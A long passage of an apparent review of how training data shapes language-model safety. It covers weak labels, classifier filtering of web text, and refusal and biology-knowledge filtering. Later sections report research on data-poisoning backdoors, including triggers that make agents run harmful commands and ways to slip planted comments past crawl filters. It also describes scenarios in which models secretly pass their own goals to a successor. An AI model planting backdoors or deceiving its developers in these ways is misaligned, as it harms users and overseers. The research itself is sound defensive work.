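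Some label models allow for correlated pairs of rules, which helps if someone suspects the overlap. It doesn't help when every rule misses the same harm. If no rule detects the harm in a request to track a partner's phone, they all label it safe, and nothing in their labels distinguishes this agreement from accuracy.

### Throwing labels away

Most weak supervision systems train on every text that at least one rule has labelled. Lang and colleagues tried keeping only the labels most likely to be right. They used a pretrained language model to find the 20 texts closest in meaning to each text, and ranked the texts by how rarely their labels differed from their neighbours' labels. Then they trained on the top 10%, 20% and so on, and used a set of correctly labelled texts to choose the best cut-off.

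Training on a selected subset of the noisy labels beat training on all of them in 61 of 70 combinations of seven text datasets, five label models and two classifiers. The average gain was 3.65 percentage points. The largest gain raised accuracy from 72% to 91% on a task about how two words in a sentence are related. Choosing the cut-off with only 100 correct labels gave broadly similar gains.

The exchange rate shows when discarding labels helps. If dropping half of 100,000 labels cuts the noise rate from 40% to 30%, their worth doubles from 4,000 clean labels to 8,000. If the noise rate starts at 20%, dropping half helps only if it brings the rate below about 7.6%. Selection therefore helps most when the labels are very noisy, provided that the selection method can identify the wrong ones.

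Selecting examples whose labels agree with those of their nearest neighbours probably can't remove the errors in a blind spot. The nearest neighbours of a phone-tracking request are other phone-tracking requests, all marked safe, so the whole cluster would look unusually clean and stay in the training data. Lang and colleagues warn that selection can skew the data towards easy cases. They recommend checking the result against correct labels and, where the stakes are high, checking subgroups separately.

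### Ten good examples per class

The correct labels used to choose settings matter more than they had seemed to. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined five ways of training on weak labels, from plain fine-tuning to elaborate schemes that reweight or correct the labels, on eight English datasets from the benchmark that Lang and colleagues had also used. Researchers usually trained on weak labels but chose the settings and when to stop by testing on hundreds or thousands of correct ones. When Zhu and colleagues used weak labels for this testing too, none of the methods did noticeably better than the labelling rules on their own.

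They then trained directly on the correct labels instead. With fewer than five examples per class, the best elaborate method still performed better. From around ten per class, plain fine-tuning on the correct examples outperformed it on most of the classification tasks. On the hardest task, finding 18 types of name in text, fine-tuning needed 400 correctly labelled sentences to outperform that method, or 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled ones.

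Using both kinds of label also worked well, and it was enough to fine-tune on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. Even with only five correct examples per class, more elaborate methods barely beat this approach. With 50 per class, the weak labels added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. The correct examples helped most when many of them contradicted the weak labels. Performance fell substantially once more than 70% of them agreed, presumably because examples that agree with the weak labels don't show the model where those labels are wrong.

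This is strong evidence against complicated methods for cleaning up weak labels, but weaker evidence against using weak labels for safety. *Stronger Than You Think*, a set of conference slides written partly in reply, argues that the benchmark datasets usually have too few classes, are balanced, or aren't specialised enough to resemble real work, and that better labelling rules are possible. Balance matters a great deal for safety because finding ten examples of a rare harm can take thousands of conversations, unless a classifier that takes little compute narrows the search first, whereas ten negative film reviews take a few minutes to collect.

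### What happens with language models

Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, tried Snorkel's method on preference pairs. In three datasets, they kept 1% to 10% of the original labels for training and relabelled the remaining training pairs with simple rules, such as preferring the longer reply or the one with fewer offensive words. They then trained reward models on the mixture.

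On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the combined rules matched the crowdworker's choice only 53% of the time. By the formula, 100,000 such labels are worth about 350 of the originals, even if the errors are random. Consistent with this, adding weak labels did not improve a reward model that already had 7,236 original labels. With only 1,448 originals, adding 1,051 of the most confident weak labels raised the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 53.1 to 54.1, and adding more lowered it again.

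The rules did better on a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled, where they matched 64% of its choices. If the errors had been random, adding all of the roughly 51,500 weak labels to the 5,726 originals would have made the mixture as useful as about 7,400 original labels. Instead, the score fell below its starting point once the weak labels passed about 2,700, probably because the errors were not random. A rule that favours long replies is wrong on every pair where the short reply is better. When the question was what year Nebraska joined the union, the label model ranked the reply "What year?" above "1867".

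Weak labels produced one large gain, on a fourth dataset. It was so small that Hauptvogel and colleagues kept all its training labels and applied the rules to newly generated pairs of replies instead. Adding 16,522 of these pairs to 989 with human labels raised the score from 71.2 to 78.2, although the test set had only 386 pairs and the results fluctuated. The researchers conclude that weak labels help mainly when original labels are scarce.

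Results are similar when labels are bought on a fixed budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), a good label costs $1 and a weak one, from a model with half a billion parameters, costs 10 cents. Llama 3 8B, a model 16 times as large, is trained on the weak labels first and then on the good ones. Buying only weak labels worked best with budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best between $64 and $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above that.

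Random errors alone would not produce that switch. Under the formula, weak labels at ten to the dollar are the better buy whenever their noise rate is below 34%, whether the budget is $50 or $50,000. The paper attributes the switch to a plateau in training on weak labels, after which another dollar's worth adds less than a good label would. Such a plateau would also be expected if the small model keeps making the same mistakes. The larger model learns the task from the first few hundred of the small model's labels, and later ones mostly repeat its mistakes.

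## Filtering web text with classifiers trained on few labels

Before pretraining, developers can remove or change harmful text in the web pages a model will learn from. Nobody can read billions of pages, so people or language models label a small sample, and a classifier trained on those labels sorts the rest. One label can therefore affect tens of thousands of documents, and a systematic error in the sample can recur throughout the collection.

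### From a crawl to a training set

Developers discard most of a web crawl before filtering it for safety. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the numbers for one recent model. The company began with 245 billion web pages and kept one copy of each identical text, which left 97 billion documents. The English documents, which it processed separately from the rest, contained 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies reduced this to 53 trillion, applying simple rules about features such as document length reduced it to 19.5 trillion, and filtering with quality classifiers reduced it to 9.7 trillion. Removing copies also affects safety, because a harmful page that appears a thousand times in the crawl would otherwise count a thousand times in training.

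The simplest safety filter is a blocklist, which removes pages that come from certain websites or contain certain words. It takes almost no compute to run, but it treats a news report about an explosion the same as a manual for causing one. A classifier can use the rest of the text to tell the two apart if someone has labelled examples of both. Developers often start with a small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and train it on the labels to return a score for harm.

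The developer then picks a threshold, the score above which a document counts as harmful. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried two thresholds in a filter for dangerous biology. The filter removed 2.0% of the documents in the last stage of pretraining with a threshold of 0.5, and 5.0% with a much lower threshold of 0.0105.

Finally, the developer can delete the flagged documents, have a language model rewrite them, or leave them in with a tag that marks them as harmful. If the classifier flags a harmless document by mistake, deletion loses that document, rewriting may add unnecessary warnings, and tagging teaches the model to associate a harmless subject with harm.

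### Why most flagged documents can be harmless

Suppose 1% of the documents in a collection of one billion are harmful. A classifier with 90% recall catches nine in ten of the harmful documents. If its false-positive rate is 2%, it also flags one in fifty of the harmless ones.

| Invented figures | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| Harmless | 19.8 million | 970.2 million | 990 million |

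Only 9 million of the 28.8 million flagged documents are harmful, so precision is about 31%. As with Ann's and Ben's flags, most of these are false alarms because harmful items are rare.

A developer who deletes everything flagged may accept a precision of 31%. The harmful share of the remaining text falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the collection loses only 2% of its harmless documents. The loss is more serious if the false alarms are concentrated in one subject. Suppose a million of the harmless documents are about preventing drug overdoses, and the classifier flags 600,000 of them. Those documents make up only 3% of the false alarms, so they barely affect the overall precision, but the model loses most of the text on a subject where a good answer can save a life. If the developer instead turns flagged documents into examples of refusal, more than two-thirds of the refusals will be based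 on harmless text.

Using two classifiers shifts the balance in a direction that depends on how the developer combines them. If both have the error rates above and make mistakes independently, the results are as follows.

| Rule (invented figures) | Harmful documents caught | Harmless documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 9.0 million | 19.8 million | 31% |
| Flag if either classifier does | 9.9 million | 39.2 million | 20% |
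| Flag only if both do | 8.1 million | 0.4 million | 95% |

Real classifiers often share training data and therefore mistakes, so combining them usually changes less than this.

People can check a filter by labeling samples of its output, but this measures precision much more easily than recall. A person who reads 1,000 flagged documents from the example will find about 310 harmful ones, enough for a decent estimate, but only about one in 1,000 documents that the classifier passed. Having people review every flagged document is also unrealistic, because it would cost about $13 million at 45 cents each, the lower estimate of what OpenAI paid per label in Kenya.

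Reflection faced a similar shortage of examples when it built a detector for scanned pages on which its text-recognition model had got stuck repeating text. It sampled more pages of the kinds likely to have this fault, then gave them less weight in the totals. By that estimate, the detector caught 92.0% of faulty pages and flagged 0.06% of clean ones. With a false-positive rate that low, precision in the invented example would be 94%. But people agree far more readily on whether text repeats itself than on whether it is harmful.

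### Ten thousand labels for 600 billion tokens

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) used a filter to decide which texts to keep, rewrite or tag. The labels came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which scored samples of FineWeb, a public web collection, from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and gave a short reason for each score. The scoring instructions assign a 1 to mild swearing, a 2 to unqualified medical advice and a 3 to a brief mention of weapons. They also give a 4 to an example sentence calling for the overthrow of a corrupt government, though another developer might well call that sentence a political opinion.

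Maini and colleagues describe the labels inconsistently. They write in the abstract that GPT-4 labelled 10,000 examples, but in the main text they call these examples "expert-annotated". In their detailed account, they attribute the scores to GPT-4o-mini, so the experts were probably not people. The number of labels is also unclear, because an appendix lists 39,000 training texts for the classifier: 30,000 from FineWeb and 9,000 from sources chosen for their toxicity, such as the forum 4chan. If 10,000 is right, there was one label for every 60 million of the 600 billion tokens that the classifier filtered, or about 40,000 documents at the average document length in Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

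The filter combined a small classifier fine-tuned on the labels with Qwen 2.5 7B, a general language model given the same scoring instructions as GPT-4o-mini. Each text got the higher of the two scores, so either classifier could flag a document on its own. Maini and colleagues chose this rule to catch as much unsafe text as possible. For the same reason, they gave unsafe examples extra weight in training, by a factor of 100 for the larger classifiers they tried. When a text was too long for a classifier to read at once, they split it into chunks and used the highest score. Using the highest score also raises the false-positive rate for long documents. If each of ten harmless chunks had an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the document would have an 18% chance.

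To test the classifiers, Maini and colleagues held back some of GPT-4o-mini's scores and treated them as the ground truth. The combined filter was stricter than the small classifier alone, but it gave higher scores to many texts that GPT-4o-mini had scored 0. A profanity checker and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, did very poorly. The test measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini rather than accuracy, so a classifier that repeats GPT-4o-mini's mistakes scores better than one that doesn't, as in the phone-tracking example. Llama Guard's poor result may also reflect a different definition of harm, since a filter that ignores mild swearing will score some texts differently from one that counts it.

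People checked some of the scores on a random sample of 128 web texts while choosing a scoring model. Llama models often gave a 4 or 5 to texts that both GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers had scored 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's light-sensitive robotic sunglasses, which opened with a joke about the sun, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Another small model found "illegal activity" in a page of Christmas worksheets for preschool children. A small sample can expose false alarms like these because they are common and obvious. But if 1% of web texts are harmful, a sample of 128 contains only one or two of them, too few to show what a model misses.

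### Rewriting and tagging instead of deleting

Maini and colleagues kept the texts that scored 0 and had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite those that scored 1 to 3 in formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a teacher's script. In one example, the caption of a postcard showing a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The team revised the rewriting instructions repeatedly because early versions produced text that left out important details. Texts that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. Llama then turned those dialogues into educational articles about the ethics.

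In the last step, tagging, the developers inserted a special warning token at a random 5% of positions in the texts that the filter had flagged. The model learns to predict this token near harmful content, and a procedure called SafeBeam uses those predictions when the finished model generates text. SafeBeam takes several possible continuations at a time, computes the probability of the warning token after each one, and discards the half where it is highest. From the rest, it keeps the continuations to which the model assigns the highest probability.

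All the models had 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, they went through the same kind of instruction tuning, which included safety examples. Nearly all of them then refused harmful requests. The differences appeared after further training on grade-school mathematics, which contains nothing harmful but tends to weaken refusals. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model complied with, according to a judge model.

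| Pretraining text | Attack success after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only texts that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten texts | 33.6% |
| Adding refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Adding ethical articles | 20.0% |
| Adding tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Deleting everything the filter flagged as even slightly unsafe made the model comply with more harmful requests. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. The improvements came from adding text such as refusal dialogues and ethical articles. These resemble the material that developers normally use in post-training, so part of the gain may come from more training on refusals rather than from better filtering. All the comparisons use the same classifier, so they don't measure how much its errors affected the results.

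The fall from 38.8% to 8.4% also depends on SafeBeam. Anyone who downloads the model and samples from it normally doesn't get that protection, so the 20.0% figure is probably a better guide for them. But tagging did seem to need pretraining. When the developers introduced the warning token only during instruction tuning, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time after the mathematics training.

### Removing knowledge of dangerous biology

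O'Brien and colleagues had the narrower aim of keeping a model from learning facts that could help someone develop a biological weapon, rather than making it refuse to share them. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter, and tested them on a public benchmark of related but less sensitive knowledge.

The filter first used a list of technical terms that Llama 3.3 70B had extracted from 24,453 documents about dangerous biology. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms passed without further checks, as about 92% of the pretraining documents did. A classifier then checked the rest. It was trained on 198,184 documents, including examples of dangerous and ordinary biology labelled by experts and general text labelled by a language model.

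This design flags a document only if both steps do, which reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. If the word list caught 95% of dangerous documents and the classifier caught 90% of those, the filter would catch about 86%. Building and running the full two-step filter took only 0.83% as many operations as training the model. About two-thirds of those operations went to running Llama 3.3 70B to prepare material for the filter, and less than a third to filtering the text.

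O'Brien and colleagues had to repair the benchmark before using it, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. For one version of the test, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. For another, they hid the other options and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

| Filter in the main stage of pretraining | Filter in the final stage | Dangerous biology, options shown | Dangerous biology, options hidden | General ability |
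|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when the answer options were hidden, but scored 9 to 10 points above chance when the options were shown, perhaps because they retained some relevant knowledge or had learned to eliminate wrong answers.

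The main advantage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter was that its effects were hard to undo. Once a model's parameters are public, anyone can train it further, and this usually removed earlier safeguards within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject that had been filtered out. Training on Wikipedia articles did not change their scores for dangerous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text.

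Ten thousand steps is not a large obstacle, because the attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run many more. O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of suitable text to be a greater obstacle, since the benchmark and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make. That argument holds only while nobody publishes a collection of truly dangerous documents.

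The filter provides little protection if the missing information is in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another model, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A chatbot that can search the web could often find such a text itself, although so could a person with the same search tool. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them resist these questions, but no combination of defences withstood further training followed by questions with the abstract supplied.

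### Why removal works for facts but not for refusals

Deleting text made models safer in *Deep Ignorance* but slightly less safe in *Safety Pretraining*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the first project wanted to remove knowledge and the second wanted to remove compliance with harmful requests. A fact about a particular virus appears in only a few documents, and a model that hasn't read them can't easily reconstruct it. Compliance doesn't depend on any particular document, because a model can learn to follow instructions from harmless examples and then follow harmful instructions too. Text about harm may also help the model recognise when to refuse.

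This explanation fits the results, and O'Brien and colleagues cite a second group that also found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models less robust. But nobody has tested it directly. The projects used different model sizes, filters and tests, whereas a proper test would remove both kinds of text from the same training collection. It would also have to account for requests such as how to spread a virus, which a model can fulfill only if it has the relevant knowledge and complies.

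When a filter is used to remove a fact from the training data, missed documents matter most, because a few of them might be enough to teach the model that fact. False alarms matter more when the flagged text is used to teach refusals, since each one may teach the model to refuse something harmless.

### When to start

Developers who add rewritten and tagged text to pretraining must also decide when to introduce it. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the data and methods of *Safety Pretraining*, which several of them had worked on, and varied only the starting point. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, adding the rewritten texts, refusals and tags at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Before any of these were added, the models trained on text that the filter had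 classified as safe.

With ordinary sampling, the models that first saw the extra material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest before any post-training, and the model that never saw it was the least safe. After the mathematics training, starting at about 20% gave the best results. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the model then had the most time to learn which texts go with the warning token.

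Results differed again for attacks that add an automatically optimised string of characters to a harmful request. With SafeBeam, starting at 20% or 60% made models much more resistant to these attacks, but with ordinary sampling, timing made no noticeable difference.

Models that start earlier also see more safety text in total, so this design does not completely separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety text did not consistently produce safer models, which suggests that timing matters too. Still, their error ranges appear to cover repeated sampling from the same models rather than repeated pretraining, and 10% or 40% might do best in another pretraining run. The finding that safe text alone works poorly is better supported because it agrees with the 43.8% result in *Safety Pretraining*, although the two teams overlap and used nearly the same setup.

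### What filtering costs

Average scores on standard tests give little sign that filtering removes useful knowledge along with harmful text, which is the usual objection to it. In *Safety Pretraining*, the average was 42.8% without filtering, 42.7% with only the safest text and 42.9% with the rewritten texts, refusals and ethical articles. But a model with 1.7 billion parameters is too weak for some of these tests to reveal a loss. All four versions scored between 18% and 21% on a common-sense test where guessing would give 20%.

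TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, is more informative, but its results conflict. The score of Maini and colleagues' model fell only slightly, from 35.2% without filtering to 34.6% with only the safest text. In Sam and colleagues' later experiment, the model trained only on safe text scored 6.0%, while the model also trained on rewritten material from the start scored 12.7%. Such different scores for nearly the same training method suggest that the two groups ran the test differently. Within the later experiment, rewriting seems to have preserved or restored facts that were lost through deletion.

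A more precise filter may also limit the loss. In *Deep Ignorance*, using the word list alone lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 44.9% to 43.2%. When the classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage, the score was 44.8%. Some loss is intended, however. The benchmark of dangerous biology includes questions about using viruses to carry genes, a technique researchers also use to develop gene therapies. Making a model unable to help an attacker with that subject also leaves it unable to help those researchers much.

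Filtering could also make a model refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues tested this with 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and concluded that their method had no apparent drawback, although their introduction mentions a modest one. Sam and colleagues found that starting earlier made models slightly more willing to answer ordinary requests with normal sampling, but slightly less willing with SafeBeam. Both groups judged the replies with GPT-4o-mini, which had also produced the scores used to train the filter. A test of 300 assorted requests could easily miss refusals concentrated on a few subjects the filter wrongly flags.

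Developers also worry that later training will erase whatever pretraining achieved. There is good evidence that facts removed by filtering stay missing, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted deliberate attempts to restore them for a long time. The evidence that refusals last is mixed. The models in *Safety Pretraining* kept more of their refusals after mathematics training, but that training was not intended to remove them. When O'Brien and colleagues trained versions of those models to undo their safety, the filtered ones did not consistently resist longer than the unfiltered ones. Prompts containing several examples of harmful compliance also overcame their refusals.

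### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues observed in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. Reflection's account of safety filtering for Beam is similarly brief and gives no removal or error rates for the filters. The company removed sexual and other material unsuitable for workplaces, and removed or obscured sensitive personal data. It plans to add filters for individual kinds of harm in future models.

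Reflection describes its quality classifier in much more detail. It tuned a judge model and tested it on a small set of documents that people had selected and labelled by hand, including well-written texts on taboo subjects. The tuning examples came mainly from outside this set. The judge agreed with the human labels with a kappa of 0.82. Reflection then used the judge to label several hundred thousand documents and trained a small classifier on those labels. On the hand-labelled set, this classifier ranked a good document above a bad one 91% of the time, compared with 65% and 52% for two widely used public classifiers and 50% for guessing.

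Quality filters can affect what a model learns about dangerous subjects as much as safety filters do. Reflection found that a standard set of rules for removing poor web text would have discarded 80% to 88% of the mathematical, scientific and programming web text that it eventually kept. Applying such rules may unintentionally remove much of the text on chemistry and biology, and taking care to preserve technical text may also preserve more of the dangerous material. The published figures for Beam don't show how much dangerous text remained, because they include neither the share of harmful documents in the crawl nor the recall of the safety filters.

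## What false, planted and one-sided documents teach a model

A filter with 90% recall leaves a tenth of the harmful documents in the training text. Their effect on the model depends largely on whether other text contradicts them. Thousands of accurate pages about aspirin contradict a false claim about it, but when a made-up word appears in only a few hundred documents, the model can learn its meaning only from those documents.

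### 250 documents and a trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger phrase appears in its input. Anyone who can put text on the web could try to plant one, and ordinary tests would miss it because they don't contain the trigger. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be impractical for a large model.

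Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the rest, all in the two smallest sizes, trained on 10 or 40. The training text included 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a rare phrase. The researchers then had the models continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the phrase, and measured the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so it is high for random text and low for normal prose. They counted an attack as successful if the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50.

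A hundred planted documents were not enough to create the backdoor in models of any size. With 250, the trigger phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller sizes also made little difference. In each case, the backdoor appeared after the model had seen roughly the same number of planted documents.

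### Why the count matters more than the share

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training text, that is

600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%

13 billion parameters: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

If an attack needed a constant 0.0035% share of the training data, it would take about 5,400 planted documents for the larger model and more than 120,000 for a collection the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. If it needs a constant number of documents, 250 would be enough in both cases. A bigger crawl would then make the attack easier, because it collects text from more places.

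The next-token loss suggests why the clean text helps so little. In the Australia example, adding accurate pages lowers the share of pages that name Sydney as the capital, and the model's prediction shifts with it. But if the added pages never contain the trigger, they don't train the model to predict anything other than gibberish after it.

In another experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of planted examples, even though their share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps then slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had spread the planted examples through training.

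Damage to a model's general quality does depend on the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predict clean text when a share ε of their training text is corrupted. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

damage = C × ε^a

If training responded smoothly to corruption, the exponent a would normally be 2. The loss is almost flat near the best parameters, so a small shift away from them, proportional to ε, raises the loss by only about ε². Halving the corrupted share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and both a and C changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare examples carrying much of what a model learns, which makes the response to corruption less smooth.

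A filter that removes half of the bad text improves a model's general quality but may not prevent a backdoor. If it removes 250 of 500 planted documents, the remaining 250 are still enough to create one.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

A model that produces gibberish after a strange phrase is annoying but not dangerous. Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant a backdoor that bypasses safety guardrails. The models trained from scratch also did not go through post-training, which might have removed the backdoor.

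Souly and colleagues tested a harmful behaviour in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on clean examples that refuse harmful requests, mixed with planted examples that comply when a trigger follows the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many planted examples the attack needed. A noise rate close to zero is therefore little protection if the wrong examples share a feature that no correct example has. Planted examples like these are an extreme and deliberate form of systematic error.

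In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted behaviour survives post-training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, which included documents planted to make the models run a harmful command when a prompt contained a trigger. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the text planted, the largest agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. With the more effective trigger, the rate for the smallest agent was 13.1%. Preference training left the rates almost unchanged, and reinforcement learning lowered them slightly at most.

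But 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, over 200 times as much planted text as in the 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the amount to 2,500 shorter documents, about 500,000 tokens, the largest agent produced the harmful command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 tries at each. They tested this with the less effective trigger and a single training run. A run with 20 times as much planted text scored lower, at 0.8%, so such small figures are mostly noise. The experiment shows that clean post-training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. It doesn't support applying the 250-document figure to harmful actions. It also can't separate the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the training data, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

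An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text that outsiders post in reader comments would get through. They inserted comments into saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through the published Olmo 3 filters. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of the pages where they survived passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13% of all pages that would pass with the inserted comment still in the text.

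At that rate, someone would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is a lot of work for a person but feasible for automated software. The number of pages needed could be much higher, because many sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't reveal. Other developers' filters may let through more or less than Olmo 3's.

### False medical claims

A model can learn from false text that nobody planted. The web is full of pages promoting miracle cures or giving outdated advice, and a filter for harmful text may pass a calm, well-written page that gives the wrong dose.

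For a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by adding false medical information to a popular training dataset, according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety service (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

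False documents can be a tiny share of the training data but a large share of what a model reads about one subject. Suppose a developer trains on a trillion tokens, and 10 million of them, or one in 100,000, falsely claim that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy. If the data also includes 10 billion tokens of accurate text on the question, the false text is 0.1% of what the model reads about it. If there are only 30 million accurate tokens, the false text is a quarter, and the model may learn to assign the false answer a probability of about 25%. This makes models more vulnerable to false text about rare diseases and new drugs than about common ones.

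Carew, a physician who reviewed the study for the medical site JournalFeed, calls its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation. A dataset with more accurate medical text might dilute the same false claims, so the study does not establish 0.001% as a fixed threshold for all models.

Standard benchmarks are bad at detecting this kind of damage. A multiple-choice exam usually gives credit if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. A model that assigns 75% to the correct answer and 25% to the false one gets full credit, yet a patient who asks it the same question in a chat could get the false answer one time in four. Even if the model got all five questions about the drug wrong in an exam of 1,000, its score would fall by only half a percentage point. Hu and colleagues saw the same problem with backdoors. Their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general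 tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

Researchers have proposed checking a model's medical answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations, such as those between drugs and diseases. Checking each claim individually can find errors that an average score can miss, but only in claims that the database covers.

### One-sided claims that mostly fade

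Text can also mislead by presenting only one side of a question. Graf and colleagues wrote short passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and mixed them into the pretraining text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then checked which company each model was more likely to favour in new sentences.

In the largest model, passages making up 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the promoted company from 52.5% to 71.5%. Even 0.001% raised it to 63.7%. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the model trained with the 0.1% share favoured that company 54.0% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. About 40% of the shift remained after fine-tuning in the smallest model, but less than 15% in the two largest.

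Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with backdoors surviving better in larger models. The results may differ because fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including questions about companies, but never exposes it to the backdoor's trigger. The two groups also used different models and measures, and with only 20 test sentences for each pair of companies, a shift of two or three points is weak evidence.

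Some developers filter web pages by having a language model rewrite them. When Graf and colleagues did this to the planted text, the rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the slanted claims, because a fluent opinion looks like content worth keeping.

### Stories about how AI behaves

A slant in what people write about AI could affect a model's behaviour more widely than a slant toward one company, which concerns only a few facts. Developers usually prompt a model to act as an AI assistant, and the model has learned what AI assistants do partly from novels, news reports and research papers about them. If most of those describe machines that deceive people, the model may become more likely to deceive people too. Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people the system is supposed to serve.

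Researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, they used word lists to remove text about AI and hostile intelligent machines, which took out 9.3% of the main pretraining data. The other two trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other. Language models wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, lectures and science fiction.

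The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the scenarios from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The invented documents covered situations like those in the scenarios based on articles, but not those in the scenarios based on textbooks. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

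| Pretraining text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text made the misaligned choice in 34% of the article-based scenarios, and the one trained on the good examples did so in 9%. The gap between them fell from 36 points before post-training to 25 points after it, so roughly 70% of it remained. The comparison is inexact because the instruction also changed.

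The bad examples did not have the same kind of lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that including bad behaviour early in training may make it easier for post-training to target. When they added the bad examples only late in pretraining, some of the increase in misaligned choices lasted through post-training.

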